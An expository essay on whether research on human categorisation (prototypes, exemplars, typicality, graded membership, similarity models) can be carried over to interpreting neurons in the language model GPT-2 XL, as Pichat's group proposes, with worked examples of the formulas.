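# Applying research on human categorisation to artificial neural networks: category membership, similarity and the limits of the analogy

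## Categories, similarity and artificial neurons: the terms of the comparison

Categorisation is sorting things into kinds, such as birds or furniture. People categorise whenever they recognise an object, name it or draw conclusions about it, and psychologists have studied how they do it for many decades. One long dispute in that research is whether similarity, meaning how alike two things are, explains why things belong to the same category. For example, a robin and a sparrow look and behave alike, but something else might explain why both count as birds.

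Since 2024 a group around Michael Pichat, at the company Neocognition, has asked a version of this question about artificial neural networks. The group works on language models, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as systems that predict the next word from the words before it. Such a model consists of a great many numbers that nobody chose by hand, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model produces one word and not another. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, therefore want to borrow from psychology, hoping to describe what a network does in terms that people already understand. They aim to use these descriptions to stop misleading or dangerous outputs and to improve models by bringing their processing closer to human reasoning.

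The same researchers warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them. Pichat (2024), in *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that part of a network that processes a word does arithmetic on a list of numbers that encodes the word, and does not "see" the word or reason about it. Pichat's own vocabulary is slightly at odds with this warning, since the essay calls a multiplication the work of an "epistemological selector" and an addition "epistemological fusion". Such names add nothing to the arithmetic unless the comparison with human categories holds up, so the terms of the comparison need some care.

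### What a category is

Logicians describe a category in two ways. Its extension is the set of its members: for "bird", every robin, sparrow and penguin. Its intension is the set of properties that define it, whatever they are. (Pichat's group also uses the older word "comprehension" for the intension.)

Two categories can have the same members (extension) but different defining properties (intension). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* gives the example of "triangular" and "trilateral", which seem to differ in meaning even though every figure with three angles has three sides and vice versa. So even a complete list of members does not settle which property defines a category. This is a problem for research on neural networks, because a researcher can record which words activate a given part of a network but has to infer what those words have in common.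 The list is also usually far from complete. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) recount in *Neuropsychology of AI* that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 describe each neuron in an older model using only the five passages that activated the neuron most strongly, so each description was a guess at an intension from a small sample of an extension.

On the classical view, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, an intension is a definition, or a list of conditions that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it. A square, for example, is a closed plane figure with four sides of equal length that meet at right angles. Without the right angles, the definition would include every rhombus, and without the equal sides it would include every rectangle. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) uses the stock example of a bachelor, defined as an unmarried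 man. On this view, a person categorises something by checking whether it meets each condition. The view is appealing partly because the same list explains how people learn a concept (by assembling its parts), how they apply it, and what it refers to.

In the classical view, similarity plays no part in deciding membership. A rectangle of 100 by 101 millimetres looks far more like a small paper square than a square field does, but the field is a square and the rectangle is not. Membership also doesn't come in degrees, because a thing either meets all the conditions or fails at least one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists and cognitive scientists now reject the view almost universally, though some philosophers defend qualified versions of it. Similarity is central to two of its best-known rivals. In prototype theories, people compare an item with a prototype,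 a summary of the category's characteristic features. In exemplar theories, they compare it with exemplars, individual members they remember.

That gives the question about people its usual form: do things belong to a category because they resemble its other members, or a prototype?

### From a word to an activation

A language model first splits text into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. In English most tokens are roughly words, but words in other languages are split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the German title of one of Einstein's papers, in which twelve words become 27 tokens.

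The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token inside the network. GPT-2 XL, the model Pichat's group experimented on, uses embeddings of 1,600 numbers. A vector's position relative to other vectors carries information, because training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. The individual numbers usually have no clear meaning.

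The embeddings pass through a series of layers, each of which alters the vectors. The largest models now have trillions of trained numbers. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion, and 48 layers. Each of its layers has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens in the passage, so the vector for "bank" differs between a text about rivers and one about loans. The feed-forward part comes next and contains the neurons in question, 6,400 in every layer.

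An artificial neuron is a small calculation. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* break it into a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, followed by a fixed function:

activation = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the vector that reaches the neuron, w is the vector of the neuron's weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot product w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. Training sets w and b, which then stay the same for every token. The activation function f reshapes the sum, and its output is the neuron's activation for that input.

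Suppose a neuron has only two inputs, with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 1, and the token's vector is x = (3, 4). The weighted sum is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2, and adding the bias gives 3. A common choice for f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 3. If the bias were −5, the total would be −3 and the activation would be zero. GPT-2 XL uses a smoother function, GELU, which turns 3 into about 2.996 and −3 into about −0.004. Otherwise, a neuron in GPT-2 XL works the same way, with 1,600 weights instead of two.

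Pichat interprets this calculation as forming a category. Each weight sets how much one input dimension counts, and the sum combines these dimensions into a new one, on which a token can score high or low.

### Measuring how alike two tokens are

Embeddings also provide a way to put a number on similarity. The dot product of two embeddings tends to be high when both have large values in the same places, but it also grows with the length of the vectors. That is awkward in simple embeddings built from word counts, where frequent words have longer vectors and so score high with almost everything. The usual remedy, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, is to divide by the two lengths:

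cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|)

The length |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in x. The result, called cosine similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

For x = (3, 4) and a second token y = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in y would not change the cosine. Jurafsky and Martin give a more realistic example, representing words by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near them in Wikipedia. The cosine is 0.996 between "information" and "digital", and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

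Both calculations use a dot product. A neuron's activation depends on one token's vector and the neuron's own weights, whereas the cosine compares two tokens' vectors without using any neuron's weights.

### The transposed question

Pichat's group uses a method it calls transposition, which takes a concept or question from human psychology and restates it for a neural network. In *Neuropsychology of AI*, they ask whether the degree to which tokens belong to a neuron's category is related to how similar the tokens are. To make this testable, they choose something measurable to stand for each concept, a step called operationalisation. A psychologist who measures hunger by the hours since a person's last meal has operationalised hunger. This measure is convenient and often reasonable, but it misleads when the person is ill and has no appetite.

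The transposition rests on these correspondences:

| In research on people | In the network | Grounds for the match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An item, such as a robin | A token | Tokens are what the network processes |
| A category, such as birds | A neuron | The hypothesis that each neuron activates for a particular property |
| Degree of membership | The neuron's activation for the token, averaged over many passages | Some neurons activate more strongly the more clearly the text has the property |
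| Similarity of two items | The cosine between two tokens' embeddings | Similarity needs a set of dimensions and a rule for comparing items on them, and the cosine supplies both |

The researchers treat human category membership as yes or no, but for artificial neurons they use a level of membership, because a neuron's activation is a number.

Applying this research to neurons also changes the question. Activation is measured for a single token and cosine for a pair, so the two cannot be compared directly. Pichat and colleagues therefore work with pairs throughout. They ask whether tokens with close activations also have a high cosine, reasoning that if membership and similarity were related, closeness in one would probably go with closeness in the other. Researchers studying people asked whether members of a category resemble a prototype or the other members, whereas Pichat and colleagues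 ask whether members with similar degrees of membership resemble each other.

### Three places where the match can fail

Each operationalisation can go wrong on its own, even if the others are sound.

A neuron may not stand for a single category. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) give the example of a neuron that responds both to images of dogs and to the concept of democracy. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several kinds of input that seem unrelated. Bills and colleagues raised another possibility, that a neuron tracks a single property for which people have no word. An observer could find it hard to tell such a neuron from a polysemantic one.

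Even if a neuron has one clear category, its activation could be a poor guide to how far a token belongs to it. The best evidence that the two match comes from neurons that react to repetition, where Bills and colleagues found that stronger repetition brought stronger activation. But they also found a neuron that activates for the word "had" only in passages about how things might have gone differently. It is unclear how to measure the degree to which "had" belongs to that neuron's category, because an average over many passages mixes hypothetical uses with ordinary ones and would change if the sample contained more hypothetical passages. Pichat and colleagues accept that setting context aside is a limitation, but argue that tokens with a high average activation are less sensitive to context than tokens with an occasional peak. This seems plausible for many neurons, though it does not help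 with a case like "had".

The cosine may reflect something other than similarity. Coffee and a cup are hardly alike, but the words often occur together, and linguists call such pairs related rather than similar. How far an embedding mixes the two depends on how it was trained. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment by Levy and Goldberg with the name "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. When the training used only two words of context on either side of each word, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools. With five words on either side, they were names such as "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", which are related to the school but not similar to it. Pichat's group also compares different vectors from those a neuron receives. It takes the cosine between GPT-2 XL's initial embeddings, which are fixed for each token, whereas attention has already altered a neuron's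 input to suit the passage.

An experiment that compares activations with cosines might find that tokens with nearly equal activations have low cosines. This could mean that membership and similarity really diverge inside the network. It could also happen because the neuron served several categories at once, because the average activation measured something other than membership, or because the cosine did not capture the way in which the tokens were alike. The result alone would not show which explanation is right, so each assumed correspondence (neuron to category, activation to membership, cosine to similarity) needs its own evidence.

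## Degree of membership, typicality and uncertainty in human categories

Pichat's group treats a neuron's activation as the degree to which a token belongs to the neuron's category. Psychologists have long used numbers to describe human categories too, and have argued about what those numbers measure, because an item can look like a borderline case for at least four different reasons.

Degree of membership is how far an item belongs to a category, usually written as a number from 0 (not a member) to 1 (fully a member). Typicality is how good an example of the category people judge the item to be. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but nobody thinks it is only partly a bird. A person is uncertain when they do not know, or cannot decide, whether an item belongs. Few people could say offhand whether 9,991 is a prime number, but its degree of membership is 0, because it equals 97 × 103. Disagreement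 is a difference between people's judgements, and it can occur without uncertainty. For example, a botanist may be sure that a tomato is a fruit and a cook equally sure that it is not.

Researchers disagree about whether any everyday item really has a degree of category membership between 0 and 1. The best candidates are items like the tomato, where even a well-informed person asked about membership may want to answer "to some extent". But experimenters cannot observe degrees of membership directly. They collect ratings, response times and yes-or-no answers, any of which can also reflect other factors, such as typicality or uncertainty.

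### Typicality ratings and response times

Most of the early evidence is about typicality. In *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories*, Rosch (1973) asked people to rate how well six items from each of eight categories fitted their idea of the category. People confirmed sentences such as "A robin is a bird" more quickly when the items were rated better examples. In *Principles of Categorization*, a 1978 survey of this research, Rosch adds that this difference in speed was far larger in ten-year-olds than in adults, and infers that children learn the good examples first.

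In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975), 209 students rated 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including fruit, furniture and weapons, on a scale of 1 to 7, where 1 meant a very good example. The instructions explained the task by comparing a true red with a purplish one, and a retriever, a very "doggy" dog, with a Pekinese. When Rosch randomly split the raters into two halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category.

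The averages are clearly reliable, but this is weak evidence that individuals agreed, because each half contained about a hundred people, and an average over that many changes little even when individuals differ a good deal. Stronger evidence is that in nine of the ten categories, 95% of the raters gave the top item the same score, 1, but this shows agreement only about the best examples. For the worst examples, the scale cannot separate typicality from membership. The instructions assigned 7 both to items that fit very poorly and to items that are not members at all, so an average of 6.5 could belong to a bad member or to a non-member.

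Typicality also affects how people use words. Rosch points out in the 1978 survey that one can say a penguin is "technically" a bird, but it would be odd to say this of a robin. In a sentence about twenty birds twittering on a telephone wire, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" would make the sentence absurd. These effects don't show that a penguin or a turkey is less than fully a bird, and people who take longer to agree that a penguin is a bird still agree.

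### What makes an example a good one

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested an explanation of typicality that goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He had suggested that the things a word applies to may overlap in various ways, as relatives do, without all sharing any one feature. Rosch and Mervis took 20 items from each of six categories and had 400 students list attributes for a minute and a half per item. Twenty students described each item, and two judges corrected obvious errors and omissions.

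Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. If 12 of the 20 pieces of furniture had legs, for example, "has legs" would add 12 to the total for a chair. Items with higher totals tended to be more typical. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Summing the scores gives each further item that shares an attribute the same weight as the one before, which may be wrong, so they repeated the analysis with the logarithms of the scores. The correlations barely changed.

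The lists contained almost nothing that could serve as a definition. In four of the categories a single attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. All the fruit shared the attribute "you eat it", which is also true of bread. Typical items had far more in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel so sure a category has a definition because they think of its best examples, which do have a lot in common.

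The study explains differences in typicality among members but does not test what makes something a member. Rosch and Mervis counted all 20 items on each list as members from the start, including "words" and "foot" as weapons and "telephone" as furniture. Tomatoes appeared on two lists, ranking 19th of 20 in typicality as a fruit and 12th of 20 as a vegetable. These ranks do not show whether a tomato is a fruit, or to what degree.

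### Better and worse odd numbers

People rate some members of a category as better examples than others even when they believe that all of them belong to it equally. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, collected ratings for categories with exact definitions, such as odd numbers. Participants rated 3 a better odd number than 447, although both leave a remainder of one when divided by two and so meet the definition equally well. When asked directly, they said that membership was all or nothing. The smooth decline in ratings of furniture from chairs to telephones therefore doesn't by itself show that chairs belong to the category fully and telephones only partly.

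People give graded ratings even when they know that a category, such as odd numbers, has no degrees of membership. Graded ratings therefore cannot show that membership is graded, although membership in other categories, such as furniture, could still be. Similarly, a neuron might activate more strongly for some tokens than for others even if all of them belonged fully to its category.

Defenders of graded concepts have two replies. Rosch had already made one in the 1978 survey, which describes typicality ratings as facts about people's judgements rather than a theory of how the mind represents categories. Any such theory has to fit these facts, so it can't predict equally fast answers for good and bad examples, for instance, but many different theories do fit them. This reply protects the typicality findings from the odd-number result, but it also means that the findings no longer support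 graded membership.

In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) concedes that concepts with explicit definitions, such as prime number and grandmother, fall outside prototype theory. A grandmother is the mother of a parent, and white hair and home-baked cookies only make her a typical one. But speakers know no such definition for most everyday words, and Hampton argues that these words may still work by resemblance to a prototype. Odd numbers would then be a special case. This seems a fair reply, but defenders of prototype theory still need evidence about membership itself in categories such as fruit and furniture, which typicality ratings cannot supply.

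### Disagreement and changed answers

Yes-or-no answers come closer to measuring membership. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students decide, for 540 pairs such as apple and fruit, whether the item belonged to the category. The students judged the same pairs again a few weeks later, and 24 other people rated how typical the items were. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes a 1979 experiment by Hampton with similar results, in which sinks, sponges, seaweed and tomatoes all fell near the edge of a category, with no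 break between members and non-members.

What does a split vote mean? Suppose that 60% of a group call chess a sport. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, warns against concluding that chess is a sport to degree 0.6, because two quite different groups would produce the same figure. In one, 60% of the people are convinced that chess is a sport and 40% are convinced that it is not. Nobody in this group changes their answer at a retest. In the other group everyone is equally unsure and says "yes" with probability 0.6 on each occasion. If the two answers are independent, the share of people who change is

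0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

or 48%. Two people picked at random also disagree about 48% of the time, and they do so in both groups, so only the retest can tell the groups apart. McCloskey and Glucksberg's participants fell in between. They changed their answers, but less often than they disagreed with one another. Some of the spread therefore came from lasting differences between people and some from each person's own wavering.

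People can waver over whether something belongs to a category even when membership is not a matter of degree. If they had to guess whether 9,991 is prime, they would disagree and change their minds, although the question has a definite answer. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that vague words in general are like this, so that there is an exact height, unknown to anyone, at which a man becomes tall. Hampton objects that nobody could explain how the word "tall" came to be attached to precisely that height.

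In a study Hampton presented in 2004, people could place borderline items "clearly" in the category, "clearly not" in it, or in between, and those who chose the middle option then picked a reason. Their choices divided evenly between ignorance, ambiguous terms, and a category name that could be taken broadly or narrowly, though for biological categories they mostly chose ignorance. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but this suggests that ignorance explains only some borderline judgements. Missing context does not seem to explain the rest, because Hampton and Dubois found that providing an elaborate scenario did not reduce disagreement or inconsistency.

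### Hampton's threshold account

Robins and penguins differ in how typical they are as birds but not in whether they are birds, and some theorists infer that typicality and membership must come from different mental processes. Hampton thinks this does not follow, and compares the case to notes on a piano. Two notes near the top of the keyboard are both clearly high, but one is higher than the other. Pitch alone determines both whether a note counts as high and how high it is.

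On Hampton's account, similarity to the prototype plays the part of pitch. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises. For membership, a person says "yes" if the item's similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold varies between people and between occasions, as does the way people think of the item and the category. If all this variation follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of a "yes" is

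P(yes) = Φ((s − θ) / σ)

Here s is the item's similarity to the prototype, θ is the average threshold and σ measures how much the threshold varies. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here gives the share of thresholds below s.

Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 10, with a threshold of θ = 5 and noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1. An item at 5 gets a "yes" half the time, an item at 6 84% of the time, and an item at 7 98% of the time. If a penguin is at 8 and a robin at 9, both get a "yes" more than 99.8% of the time, and only the typicality ratings still distinguish them.

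This curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, which has an odd consequence if one reads it as a degree of membership. A mountain is at least a physical object, as furniture is, so it would count as furniture to some minute degree. Hampton therefore prefers a curve that does reach the ends. Let L be the similarity below which an item is definitely out, and H the similarity above which it is definitely in. Then

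M = 2 × ((s − L) / (H − L))² from L up to the midpoint

M = 1 − 2 × ((H − s) / (H − L))² from the midpoint up to H

With L = 3 and H = 7, membership is 0.125 at a similarity of 4, 0.5 at 5, 0.875 at 6, and exactly 1 at 7 and above. The mountain gets 0, and the robin and the penguin get 1.

Hampton (1998) tested the account on 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, in 17 categories. He used typicality ratings from one group of people as a proxy for similarity, and yes-or-no answers about membership from a different group. After he corrected for differences between the categories' rating scales, typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people said "yes". Clear cases, such as whether a car is an animal, make such a fit easier because the answers are easy to predict. But among the 324 items that got a "yes" between 5% and 95% of the time, the correlation between predicted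 and actual rates was still 0.85.

In some categories the curve fitted badly. Items in the fish category with nearly the same typicality had "yes" rates anywhere from 20% to 90%. People called tomatoes and olives fruit more often than their typicality would suggest, and they called whales fish less often. The exceptions also included unfamiliar items such as the lamprey, which many people accepted as a fish despite its low typicality rating. Whales and tomatoes are the more serious cases for Hampton, because people may be using knowledge that overrides resemblance, and critics of similarity theories rely on such cases.

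Even where the fit is good, the account does not require partial membership. On any one occasion the item is either above or below a person's threshold, and pooling many such decisions produces the smooth curve. Hampton does allow that, in one sense, the probability of a "yes" may measure graded membership. When people say to what degree a tomato is a fruit, they may be judging how comfortable they would feel calling it one, which depends roughly on how many other speakers would agree. Nobody has yet established a scale on which the difference between 0.85 and 0.91 has a definite meaning.

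### Fuzzy sets and combined concepts

The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh took degrees of membership literally. In a fuzzy set, which Zadeh introduced in 1965, every item has a membership value from 0 to 1, and simple rules give the values for combinations:

- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values.
- "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Not A" takes 1 minus the value of A.

The rules matter because people combine concepts all the time. The handbook chapter *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example of a "trout flashlight", which readers can interpret as a flashlight for catching trout even if they have never seen the phrase before. A theory of concepts that works only for single words would be badly incomplete.

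In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith showed that Zadeh's rules give wrong answers. If a tomato is a fruit to degree 0.5, it is also "not a fruit" to degree 0.5. The rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two values, so "a tomato is a fruit and not a fruit" is half true, although it is a contradiction and should get 0. The rule for "or" takes the larger value, so "a tomato is a fruit or not a fruit" is also half true, when it should get 1.

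Osherson and Smith's other well-known example is the pet fish. A guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish but a poor example of a pet and not a very good example of a fish. If its values were 0.4 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the rule for "and" would take the smaller value and make it a pet fish only to degree 0.4. This example is weaker than the tomato, which remains a problem even when typicality and membership are kept apart. The guppy is a problem only if typicality is used as the membership value. A guppy in someone's tank is fully a pet and fully a fish, so the rule makes it fully a pet fish.

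In 1995 Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee answered the tomato problem with a method called supervaluation, which Hampton's 2007 paper describes and criticises. They leave borderline cases undecided at first, then consider every permissible way of settling them all. A sentence is true if it is true however the borderline cases are settled. Some ways of settling them make the tomato a fruit and others do not, but each makes it one or the other and none makes it both, so "fruit and not a fruit" is completely false and "fruit or not a fruit" is completely true.

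The method can still yield degrees of membership. Kamp and Partee define an item's degree as the proportion of permissible settlements that count it as a member. For example, if men between 170 and 180 centimetres are borderline cases of "tall", and no permissible settlement counts a man as tall while excluding a taller one, then every settlement is a cut-off between 170 and 180. A man of 172 centimetres is tall if the cut-off falls between 170 and 172, a fifth of the range, so he is tall to degree 0.2. Without the rule about taller men, every borderline man would be tall to degree 0.5.

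Kamp and Partee give all clear members the value 1, robins and penguins alike, so they need a separate explanation of typicality. Men can be ordered by height, but fruit has no such simple measure. People still consistently accept tomatoes and avocados as fruit more often than pumpkins and olives. Hampton's main objection is that only similarity, which Kamp and Partee wanted to do without, could plausibly explain that order. The objection seems right for fruit, though it does not affect Kamp and Partee's solution to the contradiction.

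Hampton adapts that solution to psychology, replacing the possible ways of settling the category boundary with people's actual decisions. One person on one occasion has one threshold, and the tomato cannot be both above and below it. Each person therefore rejects the claim that the tomato both is and is not a fruit, even if half of them call it a fruit. Hampton admits that this does not explain why one person on one occasion may want to answer "to some extent". To explain that, Hampton appeals to people's beliefs about how other speakers use the word.

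People's answers do not fit any of these schemes neatly. In an experiment Hampton published in 1988, no participant called a mushroom a fruit and 60% called it a vegetable, but all of them placed it among "fruits or vegetables". Zadeh's rule gives 0.6 for the combination, and so does Kamp and Partee's method if a mushroom is a vegetable in 60% of the settlements and a fruit in none. Hampton suggests that people merge the two concepts into a broader one, something like "greengroceries", and compare the mushroom with that. If so, they do not work out membership in the combined category from the two separate memberships, and a better formula for combining them would not help.

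## Whether similarity explains category membership in people

On Hampton's threshold account, people call something a fruit when it is similar enough to their prototype of a fruit. The account explains little without a way to work out how similar two things are, and it would be wrong if people regularly put things into one category while finding them more like another. Since the 1970s, some psychologists have built exact models of similarity, and others have looked for cases where people's category judgements conflict with similarity.

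Thibaut (1997), in *Similarity and Categorization*, distinguishes the models by how they represent an item. Some represent it as a point in a space with dimensions such as size and brightness, and others as a collection of features such as "has wings" and "lays eggs".

### Similarity as closeness in a space

If items are represented as points in a space, similarity should fall as distance grows. Researchers usually work out the positions from people's behaviour. They ask people to rate how similar pairs of items are, or record which items people mix up, and then use multidimensional scaling, which looks for positions that place the items rated most similar, or most often confused, closest together.

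Roger Shepard used such spaces to study generalisation, in which a person or animal that has learned something about one item applies it to another. In 1987 Shepard proposed as a universal law that generalisation falls exponentially with distance. As a formula for the similarity of x and y,

s(x, y) = e^(−c × d(x, y))

Here d is the distance and c is the decay rate, which sets how steeply similarity falls. With c = 1, similarity is 1 at a distance of 0, 0.37 at 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.05 at 3.

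Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, derive the law from a learner's uncertainty. If someone eats a mushroom and stays well, other edible mushrooms presumably fill some region of the space around it, but the learner does not know the region's position or size. On a single dimension, a region 4 units long might be equally likely to lie in any position that includes the first mushroom. The probability that it also includes a second mushroom then falls in a straight line with distance, from 3/4 at 1 unit to 1/2 at 2 units and 0 at 4 units. But the learner does not know the region's length either, and so has to average over the possible lengths. If lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are equally likely, the probabilities at distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.53, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.13. This curve falls steeply and then flattens, roughly as an exponential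 does, and some distributions of lengths make it exactly exponential.

In the derivation, the learner assumes from the start that a category of edible things exists, and uses distance only as evidence about where its boundary lies. This reverses the usual account, in which similarity explains category membership.

The law has held up well in experiments. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez had people make up names for unfamiliar objects, and the probability that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity. But when items are so alike that people often confuse them, similarity can fall off with distance more like a bell curve. Nosofsky (1988), in a reply to Daniel Ennis, discusses one proposal, that the mind represents each item as a spread of positions rather than a single point.

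### Similarity as shared features

People's judgements of similarity do not seem to be symmetric, whereas the distance from a to b is always the same as the distance from b to a. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati published in 1978, people rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other. One group judged how similar the less prominent country was to the prominent one, and another group judged the same pairs the other way round. The ratings were higher when the prominent country came second. For example, people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Neither distance nor cosine similarity can reproduce this result, because both are the same in both directions.

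Distances also limit one another, so if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a cannot be very far from c. Similarities don't always follow this rule. Jamaica is like Cuba in geography, and Cuba was like the Soviet Union in politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had hardly anything in common.

For reasons like these, Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave up distance and proposed the contrast model, in which shared features add to similarity and distinctive features take away from it:

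s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the feature sets of items a and b. A ∩ B contains the features the items share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights.

The asymmetry follows if people pay more attention to the subject of a comparison, so that α is larger than β. Suppose that someone knows 4 features that North Korea and China share, 2 that only North Korea has and 8 that only China has. If f counts features, with θ = 1, α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4. The similarity of China to North Korea is only 4 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, because China's 8 distinctive features are multiplied by α, the larger weight.

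The weight people give a feature can also depend on the question. Tversky found that people tended to choose East and West Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and also as the more different pair. This makes sense if people know more about the two Germanys and give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

It is less clear where the features come from. *On the similarity of features* objects that people identify features by noticing similarities. To list "has wings" for both a robin and a bat, someone must already have judged that two rather different limbs are alike. The contrast model can still predict similarity judgements from an existing list of features, but it does not explain the earlier judgements needed to make that list.

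### From similarity to a category

A model of categorisation also needs a rule that turns similarities into a choice. The simplest prototype model places each category's prototype at the average position of its members. For two categories A and B, with prototypes p and q, the probability that a person puts x in A is

P(A) = s(x, p) / (s(x, p) + s(x, q))

Hampton's version instead defines the prototype as a set of weighted attributes and gives each category its own threshold, so an item can belong to both categories or to neither.

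Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model, from 1986, is an exemplar model, in which people compare a new item with every member they remember:

P(A) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

S(A) is the sum of the item's similarities to every stored member of A, and S(B) is the same sum for B. Each similarity follows Shepard's law.

Suppose the members of A lie at 1 and 2 on a single dimension, the members of B lie at 5 and 6, and the decay rate is 1. A new item at 3 is at distances 2 and 1 from the members of A, so S(A) = e^(−2) + e^(−1) = 0.135 + 0.368 = 0.503. It is at distances 2 and 3 from the members of B, so S(B) = 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.185. The probability of A is 0.503/0.688, or about 0.73.

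The prototype model gives the same answer. Its prototypes lie at 1.5 and 5.5, and e^(−1.5)/(e^(−1.5) + e^(−2.5)) is also 0.73. The two models give different answers when a category has a gap in the middle. Let A's members lie at 1 and 7 and B's at 4 and 5. An item at 4 coincides with a member of B and is 3 units from the nearest member of A. Nosofsky's model therefore gives A a probability of only 0.07. The prototype model gives A a probability of 0.62, because A's average is also 4.

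With more than one dimension, Nosofsky's model also needs attention weights. In its simplest form the distance is

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a new item has the same colour as the only member of A but differs from it by 2 in size, and has the same size as the only member of B but differs from it by 2 in colour. With equal weights, both distances are 1 and the probability of A is 0.5. If colour gets a weight of 0.9, the distances become 0.2 and 1.8, and the probability of A rises to 0.83. The objects are the same, but attention has changed how similar they are.

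Nosofsky tested this in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. He used people's errors in telling 16 items apart to place the items in a space, then used that space to predict how people would sort the same items in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate only when the attention weights could change from one task to the next.

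### Similar in what respect?

Critics of these models argue, roughly, that any two things are alike in countless respects, so calling them similar means little until someone specifies which respects count. In their view, people's theories and goals determine which respects count and therefore explain why a category has the members it has, and similarity adds nothing to the explanation. If the critics are right, people should categorise things by what they know about them whenever that conflicts with how the things look.

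The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay reprinted in 1972, that how alike things are depends on who is comparing them and why. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made the point in 1985 with a plum and a lawnmower. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on without end, so counting shared properties could make them as similar as one liked.

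One answer is that people compare things in only some respects, because their senses make those respects stand out. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner write that if perception always fixed the respects, Goodman would be technically right, but psychologists could still use "similarity" as shorthand for similarity as perception constrains it. They find this answer insufficient because similarity is often quite flexible. They propose instead that the act of comparing two things fixes the respects in systematic ways, which psychologists can study.

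A result of Tversky's supports the view that the respect in which people judge similarity changes predictably with the options they are given. When people had to choose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, they most often chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they most often chose Hungary. Politics divides the first list neatly, since Poland and Hungary were both communist, and geography divides the second.

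The result is awkward for a theory that treats similarity as prior to categories, however, because people seem to have grouped the options first and then judged similarity by the features that separated the groups. If categories help determine what counts as similar, similarity cannot fully explain categories. Goldstone (1994) concludes in *The role of similarity in categorization* that similarity is constrained enough to partly explain many categories. This seems right, since Goodman's argument shows that a theory of similarity must specify which respects count and why, but not that this is impossible.

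### Theories in place of resemblance

Murphy and Medin thought that people's theories about the world determine the respects in which things count as similar. On their view, people put a thing in the category that best explains what they observe. Someone who sees a fully dressed guest jump into a swimming pool may conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the behaviour, even though almost nobody would list jumping into pools fully dressed as a feature of drunk people.

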